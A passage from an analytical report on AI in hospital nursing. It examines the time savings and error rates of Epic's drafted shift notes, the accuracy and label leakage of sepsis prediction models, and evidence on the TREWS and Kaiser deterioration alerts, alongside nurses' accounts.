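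UNC's saving works out at about 1.7 minutes per note. If that is 55% of the original time, a manual note took about three minutes and a drafted one takes about 80 seconds, two and a half times as long as at Mercy. Epic's average saving across all organisations is lower, at about one minute per note. Some nurses save 8 to 10 minutes in a 12-hour shift, or a little over 1%. Mercy's result therefore looks exceptional, and a hospital that plans for the same saving will probably be disappointed.

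Epic does not say what the 32 seconds includes. If the figure covers only the time the note is open, it excludes the time a nurse spends choosing goals in the morning and perhaps checking the flowsheet in another window. Mercy's result is also a before-and-after comparison, and the new workflow changed other things besides who typed the text.

Taken at face value, 32 seconds is enough to read a short note. An adult who reads 240 words a minute can read about 130 words in that time, with no time left for checking. An 80-word note takes 20 seconds to read, leaving 12 seconds in which the nurse might look up one or two numbers. She doesn't need to look up everything, because she spent the shift with the patient and made many of the entries herself. Knowing the patient and the entries helps her most in spotting plainly false statements, and less in checking a trend across three sets of readings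 or noticing that a comment is missing.

A short average review time can also result from a sensible pattern, in which nurses sign most notes quickly and spend longer on a few. Correcting the surgical patient's note would take about two minutes, most of it typing. If one note in five needed that much work, the other four would have to average 10 seconds for the overall average to be 32. Ten seconds might be enough for a patient whose day was uneventful, but the nurse has to read the draft to know whether anything is missing. A hospital could learn more from the spread of review times and how often nurses change drafts than from the average.

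A lightly edited draft can still contain errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of an AI tool in Epic's EHR on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries by physicians, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI versions. The abstract of the study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, reports similar overall quality scores. The AI summaries did as well or better on completeness, concision and cohesion, but worse on confabulations, which are statements the model made up. The researchers acknowledge that artificial time limits may have influenced the results, though nurses also face time limits at the end of a shift.

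The manual notes had problems too. Epic says that the number of complete, on-time notes at Mercy rose by 225%. If the number of notes due stayed the same, at most 31% were complete and on time before. Documentation auditors at Bryan Health in Nebraska told Epic that the AI-assisted notes were clearer and more complete. For many patients, the alternative to a flawed draft may have been a late or incomplete note. A nurse who would otherwise have written nothing may help the patient by signing a mediocre draft, as long as it doesn't falsely reassure the next reader.

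### Independent evidence on errors

Most independent studies of AI summaries concern doctors' documents or general chart summaries. The study closest to nursing comes from Taiwan, where developers added a language model to several hospitals' nursing information systems to draft handover notes. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that in early tests the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers told the model to use only the values in the record and required nurses to confirm every note, but they still judged the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the recorded numbers directly. They kept the model for extracting findings from radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

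If software copies the vital signs into a note straight from the flowsheet, as they propose, the nurse has fewer numbers to check and can spend her half-minute checking the sentences. This would not have helped with "vital signs stable", though, because that phrase is an interpretation and contains no number.

The most detailed figures on an Epic feature come from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, which Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises. They studied 706 summaries produced by Inpatient Insights, not the end-of-shift note, at a health system with seven hospitals. The researchers built an AI detector that splits each summary into single factual claims and looks for support in the record. They developed it on 30 summaries, checked it against physicians' judgements on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It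 flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 claims.

Yesil Science calls those claims fabricated, but the method doesn't support a term that strong. The detector and the physicians disagreed on about nine of the 295 claims in the five test summaries. If all nine were false alarms and the detector erred at the same rate elsewhere, the real rate of unsupported claims would be closer to 9% than 12%. That would still be five or six per summary. Many could be trivial, but the article does not break them down by severity.

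The summaries used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The article treats this as a serious failing. It may be one, but long hospital stays produce many near-identical notes, and Epic's *AI for Clinicians* presents the feature as a digest of recent data. The inconsistency is harder to excuse. When the tool regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. New chart entries might explain some of the changes. Where they don't, two nurses looking after the same patient could start from different accounts of him, depending on when each generated the summary.

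The researchers also surveyed users. The article calls them "clinicians" in some places and "doctors" in others, so few or no nurses may have taken part. Of the respondents, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

*OmitEHR* (2026) cites work by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-generated chart summaries, apparently from Epic's software, and flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations. Bodanki and colleagues' detector implies a hallucination rate about 200 times higher. The tools or versions may have differed, and a program that tests every claim will count small errors that a clinician would let pass. Clinicians may also miss most unsupported claims in fluent text, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on a nurse reading the draft. Physicians could settle this by checking a large sample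 of the detector's flagged claims against the chart.

Older studies of other systems found the same two kinds of error, at rates that depend heavily on the task and the counting method. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%, although the average potential for harm was low. The omissions were mostly in the history of the patient's complaint and the physical examination, where a remark about how the patient looked or answered would go. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) counted errors by sentence instead. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, it found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%, and judged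 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect care. At 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence note would have about a one-in-four chance of containing a hallucination. One of the paper's authors works for Tortus AI, a company in the field.

People also leave things out of summaries, and some recent AI systems may do better. UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* reports on a comparison at Stony Brook University of AI and human summaries for 60 long, complicated hospital stays. Physician reviewers preferred the AI summary for 95% of the stays and found fewer omissions in the AI summaries than in the human ones. Both kinds contained errors, with no significant difference in likely harm. Clinicians had helped design the system around what doctors need to know after a discharge. Nurses would need to do the same for an end-of-shift tool, because a nurse starting a night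 shift looks for different things than a doctor planning a clinic visit.

*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* tested a summary tool during real discharges on one hospital unit at Stanford. Hughes, writing for TechTarget, quotes the researchers' conclusion that such tools "may be deployed safely in clinical settings" with appropriate guardrails. The study had no comparison group and relied on the doctors who used the drafts to report on safety, so any errors they overlooked probably weren't counted.

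Software might help nurses find what an AI summary has left out. One detector, *OmitEHR*, learns from thousands of summaries by clinicians, assuming that what they chose to include was important. It then looks for similar information in the record that is missing from the AI summary. This is attractive because nobody has to label the training data by hand. However, the training examples are summaries of whole hospital stays, which doctors usually write. If doctors rarely mention that a patient seemed "not himself" one afternoon, the detector may learn to treat such remarks as unimportant.

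### Errors that pass into later notes

A documentation specialist at Bryan Health told Epic that the shift note would become "the new backbone of the chart". Art also reads earlier notes when it drafts a new one. If the day nurse had signed a note describing the surgical patient as "alert and oriented", the night draft could repeat that phrase.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested how AI-written text affects later AI summaries. The researchers added synthetic AI notes to records from MIMIC-III, a research archive of hospital data that predates language models. Some of the notes cautiously suggested a diagnosis that the record did not support. These suggestions passed into later summaries, and the standard automatic measures of summary quality did not detect them. The experiment tested only one round of added notes and did not use a real hospital's mix of human and AI text,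 so it cannot show how quickly errors would accumulate on a ward.

AI-drafted charting could also interfere with warning systems such as CONCERN, which infer a nurse's worry from how she charts. The nurse who signs a draft is responsible for all of it, including the parts she didn't write.

### The AI Now report on Epic

Wells and Park examine Epic's charting software in depth, along with HCA's scheduling software and a camera-based patient monitor. They compare Epic's claims with nurses' experience at work and analyse the company's corporate power. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error, and that judging a tool only by its technical performance is too narrow. They would say that even an accurate draft changes the job, because the nurse becomes an editor of the software's text. Their fictional nurse, Susan,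 resents spending so much of her shift at a screen fixing outputs.

The researchers held their focus groups with 16 union nurses between April and June 2026 and the larger workshop in September, and gave the nurses pseudonyms. This method can reveal problems that a time log would miss, such as a nurse's irritation at having to correct a machine, but not how often Art makes errors. According to El Financiero, Wells and Park also accept that they cannot tell whether for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals differ. HCA's reply in the newspaper concerned only its scheduling software, and the article has no response from Epic.

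Epic's own evidence has a similar weakness, since the company chose which hospitals and nurses to feature. TechTarget reports that in the Black Book Research survey of 202 nurses, 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output, and 63% said AI had added new tasks without removing old ones. Those answers covered every kind of AI at work, so they don't directly contradict Epic's figures. A nurse could save eight minutes on her shift notes and then spend them checking the start-of-shift summaries, and Epic's per-note average would count only the time saved.

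## Sepsis alerts at St. Rose and the Epic Sepsis Model

A nurse who disagrees with a drafted note can correct it before signing, and the patient's treatment does not change in the meantime. A sepsis alert allows less time because early antibiotics and fluids can save a septic patient's life. Some hospitals therefore attach a treatment protocol to the alert, and a nurse who disagrees has to object while a colleague waits for her to start treatment.

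### The incident at St. Rose

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American that a few years ago he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. The protocol required a large dose of fluids straight away, according to the Associated Press article *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025). A common starting dose in sepsis care is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 1.8 litres for a 60-kilogram woman.

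When Hart examined her, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. The catheter connects a patient to a machine that does the work of failing kidneys. Her kidneys could not get rid of the extra fluid, and Hart warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

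Perrone writes that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids, and does not mention dopamine. The physician could have ordered both, but Scientific American says the dopamine came "instead of fluids". Both articles rely on Hart, and neither quotes the physician or the charge nurse. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case and sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgement.

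The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* repeats the story, qualifying almost every claim with "reportedly." Its editors could not find a date for the event, so they used the Scientific American article's publication date. The entry lists the alert's developer as unknown. Scientific American discusses Epic's sepsis model a few paragraphs after Hart's story, so a reader might connect the two, but it does not say that Epic made the St. Rose alert.

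Neither article shows that the alert was wrong. The woman may well have had sepsis, since her blood pressure was very low and dialysis catheters are a common route for bacteria into the blood. Hart objected to the fluid order because it did not account for the woman's kidneys, so even a perfectly accurate alert would have led to the same argument.

### How an alert becomes an order

When a sepsis score passes the hospital's threshold, the protocol specifies what staff must do, and a charge nurse may pass that on as an instruction without conveying the uncertainty. For example, a bedside nurse can be told to "start fluids now" when the score means a one-in-eight chance of sepsis.

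A sepsis protocol lets nurses begin treatment before a doctor is free, since a patient in shock may not be able to wait. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, also has a quality measure for severe sepsis and septic shock, known as SEP-1. It rewards hospitals for treating sepsis early, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, an American Hospital Association case study featuring the software company Mednition, describes a hospital that raised its SEP-1 compliance from 54% to 90% with AI and a nurse-led protocol. A compliance rate measures whether staff completed the required steps, so it cannot show whether each step suited the patient.

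Once a protocol is in place, only a nurse who departs from it has to explain the decision. Hart could not prescribe dopamine himself. On his own authority he could only withhold the fluids, which to an onlooker looks much like being slow or stubborn. Scientific American says his objection came across "at least in the moment, as defiance", and that nobody acted in bad faith. The charge nurse may not have seen the catheter, and if Hart had been wrong, the delay could have killed the patient.

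A better protocol would include the exception. It could require the nurse to check for dialysis or heart failure before giving a large dose, and to call a physician at once if she finds either. Hart would then have been following the protocol when he objected, and he would have gotten a doctor's decision without one having to overhear him. Software could make the same check from the list of diagnoses, but a patient who has just arrived by ambulance may not have a list yet. Perrone reports that National Nurses United has also campaigned to protect nurses from discipline if they disregard automated advice, a protection that would come from laws and contracts.

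### The first version of Epic's model

The developer of the St. Rose alert is unknown, so nobody outside the hospital can check how often it is right. Researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model several times. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic released the model in 2018 and that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version calculates a score from 0 to 100 by applying fixed weights to inputs that include vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, among them antibiotics. Epic developed it on records from three health care organisations that it did not name.

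At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software calculated a new score every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more produced an alert. A hospital committee chose that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

In 2021, researchers there published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the septic patients, which leaves 843 that it caught, a sensitivity of 33%. Dividing 843 by 6,971 gives a positive predictive value of 12%. For 1,000 stays, the figures come to roughly this:

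| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

A nurse who examined all 180 flagged patients would find about one septic patient in eight. She could infer little from the absence of an alert, because 44 of the 820 patients without one (5.4%) developed sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

Many of the 22 correct alerts were also of little use because the patients were already being treated. The model identified 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about five per 1,000 stays. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* says the model identified only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed, but the 183 are 7% of all the septic patients. Clinicians missed only some of the septic patients, so the model must have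 identified more than 7% of those they missed.

The workload depends on how staff use the alerts. If they examined each flagged patient once per stay, they would examine about eight patients for each case of sepsis. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one who develops sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

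Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. That is true, but the threshold was within Epic's own range, and raising it would have caused the model to miss even more than two-thirds of the septic patients. The two sides also counted sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful at the bedside.

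### Alerts that come after treatment

Suppose that at 10:00 a nurse finds a patient flushed and shivering and calls a doctor, who orders blood cultures at 10:20 and antibiotics at 10:40. At 11:00 the software recalculates the score, which now includes the antibiotics, and produces an alert. At 11:30 a laboratory result completes the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation would count the alert as a prediction made half an hour early, although the nurse had suspected sepsis an hour before the alert.

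Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the first version's apparent accuracy came from cases like this. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and calculated the results three times, leaving out more of the late scores each time. The table includes the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

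| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is. In 85% of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers counted only the scores from before the first such order, the model did no better than chance.

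Researchers call this label leakage, because an input reveals part of the answer that the model is supposed to predict. An order for antibiotics is a good sign of sepsis because a clinician already suspects it. As a result, nurses may get an alert about a patient whose blood cultures they have just drawn. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, who says that hospitals need to consider when in the clinical workflow they are evaluating a model.

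The test was harsh in some respects. Doctors also order fluids and lactate tests for other reasons, so some of the "signs of treatment" may not have meant that anyone suspected sepsis. The chart also contained less information early on, with a median of 22 orders before the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time patients met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so some of the drop for Epic's model must come from the lack of early data. However, the drop for Epic's model was larger, which is what label leakage would produce.

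*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, presents the AUROC figures as percentages of accuracy, but AUROC is a different measure. A program that never produced an alert would have been useless, yet 95% accurate on these stays.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the inputs include laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' flowsheet assessments and drugs given. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, using scores the software had produced in real time.

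The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, much as Kamran and colleagues had done, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The model typically flagged the patients it correctly identified 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians placed the first such order, depending on the health system. Epic seems to have fixed much of the leakage problem. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the 2021 study, also co-authored the more favourable 2024 one.

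False alerts remain common. To compare the health systems, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of septic patients. Their figures work out at approximately the following for every 1,000 visits:

| Health system | With sepsis | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 190 | 25 | 16 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 150 | 38 | 26 |
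| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 35 | 80 | 21 | 14 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 18 | 50 | 11 | 7 |

The positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version at the same sensitivity. The first version would therefore have raised about twice as many flags to catch the same number of patients. This is a real improvement for nurses, although about seven in eight flags at Michigan would still be false.

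The model did worse at the two specialist centres, where cases are more complicated and sepsis tends to begin later in the stay. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. The score needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

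These figures treat a whole visit as one prediction, but a nurse gets an alert at a particular moment and needs to know whether the patient is about to get worse. If each alert is judged by whether sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. At Michigan, the positive predictive value was 13% for whole visits and 3% for single predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers still evaluate such models by patient. Their results can make the alerts look more reliable than a nurse would find them during a shift. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues found that this would substantially reduce the number of alerts. It would not make the remaining alerts more accurate, and a nurse might get no second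 warning about a patient who deteriorated during those eight hours.

Epic also advises against relying on the model's scores from the first hour after arrival unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's septic patients that the model caught from 60% to about 42%. Staff may recognise many of them without the model because they arrive so ill, but the absence of an alert in the first hour is not evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

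The alerts could have inflated the results by affecting which patients met the researchers' definition of sepsis. That definition required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alert could be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change when the second version replaced the first, which is reassuring, but alerts from the first version could have inflated the earlier rates in the same way.

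The definition may also set the target too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, the definition used to train Epic's second version. Seven hours may be an overestimate, because clinicians who know a survey is about sepsis will probably suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. Even so, an alert two hours before a patient meets the definition could come after a good nurse has called the doctor.

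By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures Epic gave the researchers. More than 100 organisations were still using the first. A nurse who reads that Epic's model has improved may therefore still be working with the first version.

### Whether the alerts help patients

An alert that is usually wrong can still save lives if it gets a few patients treated sooner and the false alarms do little harm. Epic made roughly this argument in 2021, when a spokesperson said its system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives". Healthcare Innovation reported that the company cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In 2024, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published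 positive results for patients.

This is a fair point, because most of the critical studies measured how well the model ranked patients, not what happened to them. Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure deaths. The studies that do look at care had different results. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues in which septic patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with Epic's model. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised project by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) in which patients got antibiotics sooner when a sepsis warning went to emergency department staff, including pharmacists. Having a pharmacist ready with the drug may account for some of that benefit, so another hospital might not get the same result from the software alone.

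### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Some of the best-known evidence in favour of sepsis alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that TREWS accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, the developers also made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which delays alerts somewhat but reduces false alarms.

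Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, or about one for every 15 encounters. Its sensitivity was 82%. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The 38% is higher than any of the positive predictive values for Epic's model, but the figures are only loosely comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently and a clinician who has just seen an alert may be more inclined to agree with it.

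The prospective study of patient outcomes, published in 2022, compared septic patients by how quickly a clinician confirmed the alert. Mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when confirmation came within three hours, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. For example, if 20 out of 100 patients with slow confirmation died, about 16 out of 100 would die with prompt confirmation.

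However, the study compared fast responses to alerts with slow ones, and it had no group of similar patients whose clinicians worked without TREWS. Two wards with the same software could differ in staffing. Nurses on the first might have four patients each, with every alert reviewed within half an hour, while nurses on the second have eight each and alerts wait until the afternoon. Fewer septic patients would probably die on the first ward even if the hospital switched TREWS off, because the nurses there would notice the signs sooner and have time to act on them.

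The researchers adjusted for as many such differences as they could, and Freethink notes that they describe the result as an association. Adjustment works for things a hospital records, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, but less well for how overstretched a team was at the time, which Freethink gives as one possible reason for a slow confirmation. Bias could also make the benefit of a quick response look smaller than it is, because clinicians may confirm alerts fastest for the patients who look sickest, and those patients are more likely to die whatever anyone does.

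The study therefore supports answering a good alert promptly, but it cannot show how many of the avoided deaths were due to the alert rather than to attentive staff. A trial could measure the alerts' effect by calculating scores for every patient but showing alerts on only half the wards, chosen at random. If septic patients did better on the wards with alerts, the improvement could be attributed to the alerts. The trial could also count how many patients without sepsis received fluids or antibiotics they didn't need.

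## Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alerts

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system that runs both hospitals and health plans, came closer to a trial of that kind. It introduced an alert system called the Advance Alert Monitor at one Northern California hospital after another. For more than two years, researchers could therefore compare patients whose alerts reached a nurse with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that didn't have the system yet. The system looks for any serious decline, including sepsis, and nurses who work outside the hospital see each alert first.

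### From the chart to the bedside

Every hour, the monitor estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will get much worse within the next 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines getting worse as an unplanned move to intensive care, or death on the ward in a patient who wanted resuscitation. The model uses vital signs, neurological status, laboratory results, length of stay, care directives and an index of the patient's diagnoses over the past year. Kaiser Permanente (2022) puts the total at almost 100 items from the record. Nurses chart some of the most important items.

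The developers trained the model on 649,418 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013, about 3% of which included a deterioration. The model sends an alert when the estimated risk reaches 8%. At that threshold, it produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and misses about half the patients who deteriorate (49% sensitivity). *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* (Kipnis, Turk and colleagues, 2016) reports that the model still did better than two other warning scores, including the National Early Warning Score, which nurses can add up by hand.

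At the two hospitals that piloted the monitor from 2013, doctors and nurses saw the scores on their own EHR screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that when Kaiser expanded the programme, it removed those displays and routed the scores through remote nurses to limit alert fatigue. Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017* (2018) describes the remote nurses as critical care nurses with a master's degree or higher.

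When an alert arrives, the remote nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the hospital's rapid response nurse. The two review the case together. The rapid response nurse then assesses the patient and contacts the physician, who can begin rescue treatment, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. Afterwards, the remote nurse monitors the chart to check that the hospital has completed the required steps. The bedside nurse does not see the score and presumably hears about it from a colleague.

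Kaiser's accounts differ on how much the remote nurses filter alerts, and none includes a count of alerts stopped. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* says they judge whether anyone on site needs to act, which spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. A flyer from Kaiser Permanente (2024) also says they decide when to alert the patient's own nurse. In the two research papers, the chart review leads straight to a phone call, and neither paper mentions a remote nurse dropping an alert. A remote nurse can dismiss an alert caused by a mistyped heart rate, but if the chart looks bad and the patient looks well, someone has to see the patient in person.

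### The 2020 study

Escobar and colleagues published their results in the New England Journal of Medicine. They followed 19 hospitals, leaving out the two pilot sites, from August 2015 to February 2019. The first hospital switched the alerts on in August 2016 and the last in January 2019. The researchers used stored records to calculate past scores for every patient and identify those who would have triggered an alert at a hospital that didn't have the programme yet. These patients formed the comparison group, which included everyone who reached the threshold in the year before the first hospital started.

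| Patients who reached the threshold | Alerts active | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Spent time in intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay of survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for age, severity of illness, diagnosis, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers put the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points. Unadjusted mortality also fell after activation at all 19 hospitals, though some of the later ones contributed only about a hundred patients. Kaiser's 2017 nursing report had given early estimates of 32% and 46% lower odds of death, so the effect looked much smaller in the larger study.

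This is better evidence than the TREWS study offers, because the comparison patients' doctors and nurses received no alerts, so the comparison did not depend on how quickly staff responded to them. It is weaker than a randomised trial because only the first three hospitals started in random order. The order of the rest depended on geography and the availability of the teams who set up the programme. Patients with alerts also tended to arrive later in the study than those without. The researchers could adjust for a steady improvement in Kaiser's care, but less easily for changes that reached each hospital at the same time as the alerts.

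One such change was in staffing. Hospitals in the programme had rapid response nurses on duty at all hours with no patients of their own, and Paulson and colleagues count standardised staffing among the programme's results. A nurse who is free to go to any worrying patient might save lives without a prediction model. The study included no hospitals that had the nurses but not the alerts, so it cannot separate their effects. The researchers also looked for differences in treatments and in the measurement of vital signs, and found none that could explain the lower mortality. They accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could have caused it. The patients were insured members of a highly integrated system, which makes the result harder to apply to other hospitals.

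Kaiser presents the result with more confidence than is expressed in the paper. It says on a company web page that the system was "responsible for saving 520 lives per year" during the study. That number comes from the paper, where it has a confidence interval of 209 to 831. But the alerts were active for only 15,487 of the stays, so if they reduced mortality by 3.8 percentage points, they prevented about 590 deaths over the whole study. The 520 figure makes more sense as an estimate for a year in which every hospital has the programme, and it assumes that the programme caused the entire difference in mortality.

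Later evaluations add little on deaths. The review *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* includes a project by Martinez and colleagues that covered all 21 hospitals and 11,723 cases and controls. According to the review, the programme supported earlier management of high-risk patients and more uniform work by the rapid response teams, which are changes in how staff work. Kaiser could get firmer evidence on deaths without a randomised trial by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design to study Epic's deterioration score on four wards of an academic hospital. The comparison is useful because a patient with a 7.9% risk is hardly different from one with an 8.1%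 risk, but only the second triggers the response.

### Elven Mitchell's account

Elven Mitchell is an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, and serves on its rapid response team. He told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a centralised monitoring team are false positives. He said hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert at the bedside, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

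The article does not name the system, but he almost certainly means the Advance Alert Monitor. According to Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025), all 21 of its Northern California hospitals, including Modesto, have used the monitor since 2019, and rapid response nurses assess flagged patients at the bedside. In 2024, National Nurses United's magazine quoted an E.C. Mitchell with the same job at the same hospital in a passage about false "advanced alert monitoring" alarms. He said he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts, because he has to call the attending physician and both of them then write a report.

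He considered the missed patients a bigger problem. He said the system "doesn't really catch the problem patients" and gives staff a false sense of security. He finds the sickest patients by going round the wards and asking nurses whether they are worried about anyone.

Other Kaiser nurses have complained about the monitor by name. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the California Nurses Association, says in KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) that nurses had reported that the tool gave inaccurate alarms and missed some patients. She works in a family medicine clinic, so she was probably passing on what hospital colleagues had told her.

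Kaiser told Scientific American that its AI monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests the tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. It gave KQED a similar statement, adding that AI "does not replace human assessment". Neither statement includes a false-alert rate, which Kaiser could presumably calculate from the reports that Mitchell and the physicians write.

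### How both can be right

Mitchell's estimate is compatible with Kaiser's figures. A patient exactly at the threshold has an 8% chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Patients with higher scores are at greater risk, but most flagged patients still avoid the events that the model predicts. In the comparison group, where no alert could have changed the outcome, 20.9% spent time in intensive care and 14.4% died in hospital, so about 65% or more avoided both during their entire stay.

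By that measure, "half" is an underestimate. Mitchell may be using a broader definition of a correct alert, since a nurse who finds a patient struggling to breathe and gets him extra oxygen is unlikely to call the alert false, even if he never goes to intensive care. The remote nurses may also have removed some false alerts before they reached Modesto. Even a successful alert can look false afterwards, because if a doctor changes a patient's treatment and he improves, nobody can tell whether he would have deteriorated without the change.

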